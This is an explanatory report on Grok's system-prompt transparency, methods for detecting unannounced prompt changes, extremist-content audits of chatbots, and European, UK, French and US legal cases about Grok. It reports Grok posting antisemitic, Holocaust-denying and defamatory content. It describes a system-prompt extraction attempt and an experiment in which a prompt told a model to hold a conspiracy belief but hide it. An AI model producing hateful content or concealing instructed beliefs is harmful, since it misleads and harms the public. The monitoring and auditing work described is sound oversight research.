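Saved posts show what a bot published, but not which instructions it was following. Outsiders can read any prompts that the operator has released, or question the bot repeatedly and look for changes in its answers. Neither method lets them confirm what a particular reply was based on.

### What does a published prompt prove?

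When an operator publishes a chatbot's prompt, readers cannot tell whether the live bot receives the same text. Publication can still be valuable. In July 2025, it let outsiders find Grok's "politically incorrect" instruction.

xAI's files are templates, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks software projects. The live software fills in the blanks and may add further text, and one of the lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts never appeared in the published history. xAI could also switch models, loosen a filter or change the search tool without altering a word of the prompt.

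Asking a chatbot for its instructions is not a reliable way to learn them. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison describes a user who asked the model for its prompt in July 2025. The model withheld it and answered "Yes" when asked whether it had instructions to do so. This seemed to be a reversal, because xAI's Igor Babuschkin had earlier written that "we do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Willison then learned that the refusal might have been a display fault. Another user did get the model to print a prompt, but it may have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search, so neither answer was good evidence of the model's real instructions.

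### What do companies publish?

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025. It found no transparency about system prompts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Only Anthropic and xAI published theirs.

xAI's collection was the broader of the two. It included prompts for the chat assistant, the @grok reply bot and the "Explain" feature on X, as well as text that xAI adds to requests sent through its interface for programmers. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and promised to log changes to them. It leaves out the interface for programmers, and in 2025 the published text also lacked the descriptions of Claude's tools.

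The institute described xAI's prompt releases as regular, but they seem to have stopped that month. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to its prompts, although the company had updated other projects in September. Since November it had released Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6 and restricted image editing on X. The public files are therefore probably out of date, though xAI may have made these changes without altering its prompts. The files also had 66 open issues and 27 proposed edits, even though xAI had promised to publish its prompts so that the public could comment on them.

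In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, and he converted it into dated files to see what had changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. xAI included the main prompt when it released the code of its programming tool Grok Build in 2026, but Willison noted that the release was a single commit (a saved set of changes), so outsiders couldn't trace how it had developed.

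Anthropic's archive is a better record than xAI's, but readers still have to trust that it matches the live product.

### Grok's changing scores

The clearest evidence of an unannounced and undocumented change to a chatbot comes from a study that began with a reply by @grok. A user had asked the bot about a plan to extend the EU's Erasmus exchange programme to North Africa. Grok mentioned "native interests" and later cited Frank Salter, whose ethnonationalist theory treats ethnic groups as extended families with a genetic interest in staying separate. Mainstream evolutionary biology rejects this theory.

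Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate a statement based on Salter's theory from 0 (completely unreliable) to 100 (fully supported by scientific consensus). The statement began with accepted ideas about helping relatives, then claimed that migration and mixing erode a population's "genetic continuity" and the benefits of cohesion. The models also rated a sound statement about natural selection and a false one about parents passing muscles built by exercise to their children. All the models rated these two correctly, averaging 95 to 100 for the sound statement and 0 to 5 for the false one.

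The researchers sent each statement to the API 20 to 30 times at the least random setting. They also typed it into the free web versions, using two accounts per model and a new chat for every run. They did this four times between October 2025 and February 2026.

| Dates | Grok version tested | Mean score on the web | Mean score through the interface for programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
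| 8 to 11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| 23 to 24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14 to 15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

In the first round, Grok's web scores ranged from 10 to 92. A week or so later they had settled around 71, while the scores through the interface for programmers had not moved. Scarso and colleagues attribute this to an unannounced update. On 7 November, Musk had reposted a claim, attributed to sources inside xAI, that the company had updated Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official documentation. They write that the change happened "overnight", but they collected no data between 3 and 8 November, so they cannot tell how quickly it happened.

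The web score of 71 could reflect a different model rather than a new prompt. Grok 4 Fast, a quicker model, gave the statement exactly 70 every time through the interface for programmers in late November, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 74.8. The web score is much closer to these than to Grok 4's 24.8. xAI may therefore have started sending free web users to a Fast model without changing the prompt, but only xAI could confirm which change it made.

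By February, the web version of Grok 4.1 Fast had gone to the other extreme, answering 0 in 13 of 15 runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. In one run it wrote 40 and then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown, because Grok's slower reasoning versions gave moderate scores on the web and never a zero. But xAI might have added an instruction or filter to make Grok reject such claims. Either way, a 0 would mislead a reader less than a 75.

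Other developers' products also differed between interfaces, though by less. In February, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15.0 through the interface for programmers and 35.7 on the web. In November, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a score in all 15 web runs, on the grounds that a number would lend the claim scientific credibility, but it gave 25 every time through the interface for programmers. Claude Opus 4.6 did not refuse on the web in February and gave the statement 15. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February, while its successor never refused. An auditor who tests only the interface for programmers, as most researchers do, can therefore misjudge the public product in either direction.

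The study used only one contested claim, and the model had to answer with a single number and no explanation, so a score of 40 might reflect agreement with the biology but not the conclusion. Each version had only 15 web runs, so a few odd answers can shift its mean. The paper's claim that the Fast versions scored two to five times higher than all other models is also exaggerated, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 45. The researchers tested Grok as a chat assistant, but @grok's public replies have their own prompt and may have changed at other times or not at all.

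### Detecting a new prompt from the answers

Scarso and colleagues found the November change partly because they happened to be testing Grok that week. An auditor could instead test a bot on a schedule. *Don't Change My View* adapts a statistical method to do this using only the bot's answers.

The auditor first chooses a few open questions on a sensitive subject and asks each of them several times, then does the same on a later date. A language model converts every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the vectors from each date, giving $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and calculates how similar the averages are:

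$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert \mu_1 \rVert \, \lVert \mu_2 \rVert}$$

If $s$ is 1, the two averages point in the same direction. A model words its answers differently each time, so $s$ will be slightly below 1 even if nothing has changed. To see how far chance alone could lower it, the auditor mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates $s$. The auditor repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which $s$ is as low as the original value or lower. If the p-value is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the bot has changed.

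The researchers tried this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, using pairs of short prompts. In one experiment, the second prompt gave the model a religious outlook. In the other, it told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it openly, and the test questions covered only general politics. The researchers also added a conservative Christian outlook to Grok 4's long, published prompt.

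| Experiment | Changed prompts detected | False alarms when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook, three models | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Hidden conspiracy belief, three models | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4's published prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These are good results, especially for the hidden beliefs, which a reader might never notice. The Grok result is weaker than it looks because all 37 detections involved the same edit.

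The method detects only change, so a bot that was already biased when the auditor took the first sample would pass every later test. A positive result also doesn't show what changed, and earlier work found that even a spelling mistake in the prompt can cause one. The auditor therefore has to read the answers before accusing anybody of manipulation.

News and search results would also change a live reply bot's answers, so auditors should ask about settled matters that need no search. An auditor who tests an unchanged bot every day at a threshold of 0.05 will get about 18 false alarms a year. Repeating each positive test with fresh answers would cut that to about one, if the two tests are independent.

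### Comparing chatbots on extremist content

Independent groups can also compare how chatbots handle the same extremist material. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published its first index of this kind in January 2026. According to ADL (2026), both people and AI systems rated more than 25,000 chats with six models, in 37 sub-categories.

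The ADL tested the chatbots between August and October 2025, with testers behaving like ordinary users and not trying to break the safeguards. Jewish Insider (2026) lists three categories of content: "anti-Jewish" content, such as classic stereotypes; "anti-Zionist" content; and "extremist" narratives and conspiracy theories. In one test, the ADL asked the models to summarise an article that denied the Holocaust and provide talking points to support it. A model scored higher if it refused and explained why. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* gives the overall scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

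Models did best on survey questions and worst when summarising documents, as 24tv.ua's *Grok назвали самым антисемитским на рынке искусственного интеллекта* reports, and they had the most trouble with extremist material. The difference between tasks may help explain why Grok did so badly here but firmly condemned Nazism in the political audit described earlier. That audit asked for the model's opinion, while the ADL also asked models to work with hateful documents. The two tests probably also covered different versions of Grok.

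Grok's score of 21 reflects how it responded to material chosen to test it. It does not mean that 79% of Grok's answers were antisemitic, and most people who tag @grok ask about something else. The overall score also depends on the ADL's judgment about what to include. People disagree about when criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitic, so a reader who rejects the ADL's view would need the scores for each category. Rewarding refusal could also penalise a model that accurately summarised a denialist article for a historian without endorsing it.

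In July 2026 the ADL published a follow-up. All the chatbots it tested were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. Кенер (2026) reports in *Чат-боты с ИИ не могут выявить антисемитизм на фарси* that the sample was 800 responses from four platforms.

### What do users want to know?

Few people read prompt files on GitHub, but many would like to know what their chatbot has been told. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people after showing them examples of real system prompts. About 68% definitely wanted some transparency, another 21% wanted it in certain situations, and 11% wanted none. Only 12% had not known that system prompts existed.

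Respondents differed more about the form in which a chatbot should show its instructions. Across all the moments when it might do so, they chose the full prompt 27% of the time and a summary 23%. The most popular moments were first use (60%), a system update (55%) and a visit to the settings page (55%). When asked to divide 100 points among possible risks, respondents gave the most to biased worldviews in the prompt. One wrote that on subjects such as politics they would be "very curious to know if ideological shaping was occurring".

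The sample was small, and participants were probably more interested in AI than the general public, since 44% used it at least daily. The questions also concerned people's own chats. Someone who reads a reply by @grok has no settings page to open, but the operator could link to a short summary, the full prompt and a list of recent changes from the bot's profile.

### Does openness help people evade the rules?

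Companies have reasons to keep prompts secret. Someone who knows the exact rules can look for wording they don't cover, and a competitor can copy them. In the survey, 73% of respondents considered security risks a valid argument against publication and 57% said the same about the risk of misuse, but most still wanted transparency.

Keeping prompts secret offers limited protection because they leak. Neumann and colleagues took most of the 1,309 prompts in their dataset from public GitHub collections, the most popular of which had about 66,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes). Some of these prompts came from closed products. A determined attacker can consult such a collection or experiment on the bot, as trolls did with Grok, while an ordinary reader will probably do neither. Anthropic publishes its prompts, and Claude still came first in the ADL's index. This is only one example, and Claude's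 training probably matters more than its prompt, but it suggests that a company can publish its prompts and still have strong safeguards.

The objection is stronger for some parts of the configuration than others. If an operator published its list of blocked phrases or the exact score at which its filter rejects a draft, people could adjust their posts to get around them. Instructions about tone, politics and trusted sources affect what the public reads and are of little use to an attacker, so an operator could publish these and show the rest to auditors in confidence.

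### What would add assurance?

The simplest improvement would be a dated change log. It should list when each version went live, the text of the prompt, the model in use and any changes to filters or routing. After the July failure, Willison urged xAI to update its public files automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. If xAI had done this and included routing changes, Scarso and colleagues could have looked up what happened in early November.

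Signed records would make it harder for an operator to misrepresent how a chatbot was configured in the past. The operator would compute a fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes with any edit, then sign it with a digital key that only the operator holds and publish it with the date. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the text, so it could cover confidential parts too. If the bot later failed, the operator would give the full configuration to an auditor, who would recalculate the fingerprint. A mismatch would show that the operator had supplied a different version from the one it signed.

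But an operator could sign one prompt and run another. To rule this out, an auditor needs access to the live system. There they can record exactly what the software sends to the model for a random sample of replies and compare it with the signed prompt.

Researchers need access to evidence that the public cannot see, including deleted posts and the threads and search results the chatbot used to write them. Without this access, nobody outside xAI can establish how many hateful posts @grok published in July 2025. EU law gives approved researchers a way to get some platform data.

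Auditors should also test the interface that the public uses. For @grok, that means tagging it in threads on X from several ordinary accounts, without warning, because an operator that recognised the auditor's account could give it better answers. Provoking the bot in public could spread harmful posts, so the operator could provide a private copy for hostile tests. The auditor could then ask the copy and the public bot the same harmless questions to check that they behave alike.

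## What do laws require of platforms that run chatbots, and how are they enforced?

Operators are unlikely to give auditors that much access unless a law requires it. Very few laws mention public reply bots, so regulators have mostly applied existing rules on illegal content, personal data and the risks of large platforms. The table lists the main European cases about Grok. No penalty had been publicly reported in any of them by early December 2026.

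| Authority | Law | Subject of the case | Latest reported stage | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Open since January 2026 | 6% of worldwide revenue |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | General Data Protection Regulation | Use of personal data in sexualised images | Open since February 2026 | 4% of worldwide revenue |
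| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Online Safety Act | Illegal content on X, and how X handles reports of it | Weighing the evidence in October 2026 | 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Paris prosecutors and judges | French criminal law | Holocaust denial, sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and other suspected offences | Investigating judges in charge since May 2026 | Criminal penalties |

### What EU law asks of a very large platform

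The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It sets out how platforms must deal with illegal content, while other EU and national laws define what is illegal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, have extra duties. Three of its articles matter most for a chatbot built into such a platform.

Under Article 34, the platform has to carry out a systemic risk assessment, an analysis of how its service could harm users or society, at least once a year. The risks include the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or public debate, and harm to minors or people's well-being. The assessment has to cover "related systems" as well as the service itself. The platform also has to assess any new function that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks before deploying it.

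Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. For a bot, these could include filters, limits on what it can do or a different design. Article 42 requires the platform to send its results to the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, and later publish them.

A platform that wants to let its bot edit any photograph in a public thread should first work out how people might misuse the feature, choose safeguards and report to the Commission. It is less clear how this duty applies to a small change in the bot's instructions. The update that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 affected every reply, but an engineer is unlikely to have called it critical beforehand. A platform could assess its whole procedure for releasing changes, so that it doesn't have to decide whether the duty applies to each edit.

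The legality of a bot's post can also vary within the EU. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in France but not in every member state. The risk assessment covers more than illegal content. A platform may have to consider how thousands of hateful replies affect a minority's rights, even if most of the replies are lawful.

### The Commission's case against X

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok's integration into X on 26 January 2026. According to its notice, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. It is also examining whether X sent it the special report due before critical functions are deployed. The notice mentions sexually explicit images,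 some of which may be child abuse material, and says the risks have apparently "materialised". It does not mention antisemitic posts, though the duty to assess illegal content would cover those that break national law.

On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 investigation into how X ranks posts. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that it now includes X's announced switch to a ranking system based on Grok. The two cases could therefore cover both what the bot publishes and how a related model distributes posts.

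Before reaching a final decision, the Commission may impose measures if X makes no significant changes, or accept commitments from X to fix the problems (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Commitments can bring faster improvements, but they may leave open whether the company broke the law. More than ten months after the case began, Vergnolle still treated its outcome as undecided.

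### Did X ever assess Grok?

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She then examined whether X had a legal reason to leave it out. Drawing on corporate law, she concluded that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X had to assess it either way.

The distinction may still affect how far the duty reaches. If @grok is part of X, its replies are part of what X does, like the ranking of posts. If it is a related system, X could try to limit the assessment to Grok's effects on the platform. The separate app is the hardest case, because an image that someone makes there and never posts on X may fall outside X's assessment. Vergnolle wants the Commission to state clearly what counts as a related system, so that platforms cannot choose to leave out integrated services.

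She also found that X took a narrow view of protecting minors, focusing mostly on checking users' ages and limiting children's access. Age checks don't protect a child who has no account but whose photograph a stranger asks a bot to alter. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item" because it said its controls were managing the risk.

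Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that X's 2026 report acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. However, X mostly treated this as a risk from images made elsewhere. That emphasis is odd, since X's own bot had published huge numbers of such images that January, and it is consistent with Vergnolle's complaint.

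### What the €120 million fine was for

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over the blue tick beside users' names, poor records of advertisements, and the withholding of data from researchers. The fine did not concern anything Grok had posted. According to News' *EU accepts Musk’s proposed changes to X* (2026), X had begun giving ticks to all paying subscribers, and the Commission considered this misleading because the tick had previously shown that Twitter had verified the account.

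Access to public data matters for chatbots because outsiders need public posts to study how a bot behaves. In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix its problems with advertising and data access. X agreed to give eligible researchers free and timely access through its API and to make clear in its terms that they may scrape public data, according to Pala (2026), in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*. This could make it easier to collect @grok's replies, though not to recover deleted ones.

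X has six months to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will check the result. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had called X's original plan "overall inadequate". X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine.

### Data protection and the new ban

Data protection law can help people in altered photographs even if they have never used the platform, because a recognisable picture of a person is personal data no matter who uploads it. On 17 February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced a "large-scale inquiry" into whether Grok's sexualised images broke the EU's data protection rules. Ireland is leading the inquiry because X has its European headquarters in Dublin (Kapoor, 2026, *Ireland launches data protection probe into Grok's deepfakes*). The Irish regulator had been investigating X's use of personal data to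 train AI models since 2025. Britain's data regulator also opened an investigation in February 2026.

The EU also changed its AI Act in response to the Grok images. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell, put into service or use AI systems in the EU that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), a provider may not place a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. The rule is not limited to apps made for undressing people, so a general image tool like Grok's could break it if its filters are too weak.

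It is still uncertain how strong the filters must be. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the percentage allows a larger fine when turnover exceeds €500 million.

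Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators for the AI Act 15 months after the deadline. The ban covers only images, so it would not have applied to Grok's praise of Hitler.

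### Britain: three separate matters

The UK's Online Safety Act applies mainly to services where users share content with one another. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, and reassess it before making a significant change. They must also take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering the most serious illegal material, remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it, and make reporting easy. Services that allow pornography must keep children from accessing it.

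On 14 October 2026, Ofcom published an update on X that deals with three matters, only two of which concern Grok.

In May, X promised to review user reports of suspected terrorist or hateful content within an average of 24 hours, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, measured over three months. According to its first quarterly report, X met both targets. Ofcom is checking the figures against its own tests and remains concerned about whether X removes illegal posts after reviewing them. Ofcom has also heard mixed accounts of X's promised work with outside experts.

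These targets suit ordinary posts better than a malfunctioning bot. X could meet both targets while taking 100 hours to review 15% of reports, because reviewing the other 85% in 10 hours would bring the average down to 23.5 hours. The Grok failure of July 2025 lasted about 16 hours, so a similar episode could end before X had reviewed many of the reports about it.

Ofcom opened a separate investigation of the @grok account in January. It has gathered evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X made moderation decisions, and is now deciding whether X complied. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think that X did not, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. During the investigation, Ofcom also found that accounts without verified ages could sometimes see pornography on X. X has since changed its service,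 and Ofcom has dropped that part of the investigation, though it still monitors the age checks.

Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. A person who talks privately to a bot is not necessarily sharing anything with another user. Ofcom nevertheless persuaded SpaceXAI to restrict the app. In January the company blocked images of real people in revealing clothes, though reporters could still obtain sexualised ones. It has since blocked people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image generator, and stopped companions such as Ani from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. The company made these changes without any finding that it had broken the Act, so it is unclear how Ofcom could respond if the company reversed them.

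In October, Ofcom also began investigating whether Meta met its duty to adequately assess the risks of a new feature, Instagram Instants, before launching it.

### The criminal case in Paris

The French case began in January 2025 with complaints about biased algorithms on X, before any of Grok's major failures. Prosecutors widened it after a Grok post that November. The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* reports that the bot claimed, in French, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". Holocaust deniers have long made this claim. Grok also listed Jewish public figures.

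The Auschwitz Memorial drew attention to the exchange, several French ministers reported the posts to prosecutors, and two rights groups filed a criminal complaint. Grok later posted that the reply was wrong and had been deleted, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. The posts appeared four months after xAI apologised for the July failure and promised fixes.

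In January 2026, prosecutors added sexual deepfakes to the case. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February. Prosecutors said their aim was to ensure that X "complies with French law", according to Global News' *Police raid, search X office in Paris, summon Elon Musk for questioning* (2026). Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, did not attend voluntary interviews set for 20 April. Investigating judges took over in May, and prosecutors asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). A formal investigation can lead to a trial but is not a finding of guilt. Musk has called the original accusations politically motivated.

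Prosecutors also point to a change in how X detects child abuse images. In 2025, X replaced an outside tool, SAFER, with its own system. Between June and October, the number of reports about France that X sent to the American centre that collects them fell by 81.4%, according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026). The new system may have missed more images, but the timing alone does not prove this.

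It may be difficult to convict anyone over the Holocaust post, because legislators wrote laws against Holocaust denial for people who choose to deny a crime, and a language model makes no such choice. Prosecutors would probably have to link the post to decisions by the companies or their managers, such as releasing the bot without adequate safeguards. The prosecutors say experts they consulted believe safeguards could have prevented Grok's output. In March they also told American authorities that someone may have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI, but the published accounts contain no evidence for this.

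Malaysia and Indonesia had both blocked Grok by mid-February 2026, according to Kapoor, without waiting for investigations of this kind. A block can quickly put pressure on a company, but it also cuts people off from harmless uses of the chatbot. It may not remove images already posted on X, where anyone can repost them under another account.

### American free-speech law

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from banning most speech merely because it is hateful. Exceptions include threats, incitement to imminent lawless action, defamation and child sexual abuse material. Praise of Hitler usually falls under none of these. Nate Persily told The Washington Post that any broad attempt to restrict hateful but lawful speech by AI tools would violate the Constitution. Most of the July posts that led to demands for action were therefore probably lawful in the US.

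Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as such at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death. Even if a chatbot has no rights, its developer may claim a right to decide what to publish, and readers may claim a right to receive the output.

Persily thought that a judge might hold a developer responsible when its tool defames someone. Grok's false accusation that a woman had celebrated children's deaths is an example of a statement that could lead to such a ruling. But in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. The statement had appeared in one person's private chat, the reader had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. A claim against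 @grok's operator could be stronger because a public reply under a viral post has many more readers, most of whom never accepted such a warning.

The operator might also rely on Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. This is why people generally cannot sue X over a user's defamatory post. But the law counts anyone who helps create or develop information, even "in part", as a provider of it, and a model that composes a new sentence seems to help create information.

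An operator could reply that the content came from the user's request and the sources the bot retrieved. This argument is most plausible when a user dictates a sentence for the bot to repeat, and least plausible when the bot invents a crime. For an outside company's bot, such as Perplexity's, X would have the ordinary defence of a host. X would find it harder to argue that @grok is a third party while the same corporate group runs the platform and develops the model. No final court ruling has settled how Section 230 applies to a chatbot's own words.

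US law is stricter about sexual images. The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule helps after an image is published, but it does not require operators to test their bots beforehand.

State chatbot laws mostly deal with emotional dependence. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to take measures to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors. Since November 2025, New York has required a similar procedure and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. These laws could apply to characters like Ani. A bot that answers strangers once in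 a public thread probably isn't a companion under either law, and neither law bans hateful posts.

Virginia's lawsuit instead alleges that the company profited from the abuse of Grok's image tools. Such claims could cost more than any fine so far. In a filing for its stock market launch, SpaceX put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic, nearly four times the EU's fine on X.

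Persily suggested a different kind of law, one that would require independent oversight of training data and regular testing of what models produce. Such a law would not dictate what a bot writes, but it may face constitutional problems too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech. A law that required operators to publish their test results for hateful content could be challenged on the same grounds.

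### Too little enforcement, or too much?

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when existing duties should have prevented the image abuse. The Commission's record partly supports her view. It has issued preliminary findings of DSA breaches in 20 cases but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). The Commission answers that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants platforms to improve, not to collect fines. This is a reasonable defence of careful work, but it does little to help the people in altered photographs, which can spread for months while officials gather evidence.

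The US government argues that Europe is already doing too much. In September 2026, the Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine, as Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports. The department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority over American companies outside its jurisdiction. US officials have also described the DSA as censorship. The Commission says it has plenty of evidence and that the EU has a sovereign right to make laws protecting its citizens.

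The censorship objection is weak against this fine, because ticks, advertising records and data access have little to do with which opinions X may publish. It is stronger against the duty to reduce systemic risks. Terms such as "public debate" and "well-being" are broad, and a platform facing a fine of 6% of its revenue may block any reply about immigration or Israel that could cause trouble. Regulators could reduce this danger by asking how an operator tests and monitors its bot, and by examining how often its filters block accurate replies. Rules against illegal images of children are much easier to justify, because few people defend a right to publish them.

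Another criticism is that the DSA lets platforms assess their own risks. X, for example, decided what to include in its reports and how serious the risks were. Outside auditors are supposed to correct such judgments, and sometimes they do. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. They also report that FTI concluded AliExpress had not shown its safeguards to be effective enough, although AliExpress had rated fraud on its site as a very low risk.

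But many auditors declined to assess subjects that regulators were already investigating, because the regulators had evidence the auditors could not see. KPMG did this for parts of its TikTok audit, and Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the online shop Shein. An investigation can therefore leave its subject without the yearly outside audit, sometimes for years.

The Commission can reject a platform's risk assessment. In November 2026, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed the risks of its personalised feed, which can repeatedly show vulnerable users material about sadness or body image. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists possible remedies, including testing the algorithm regularly and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. If the Commission reached a similar conclusion about X, it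 could ask for comparable changes to Grok, such as regular tests of the public bot and a risk assessment before each major new function.
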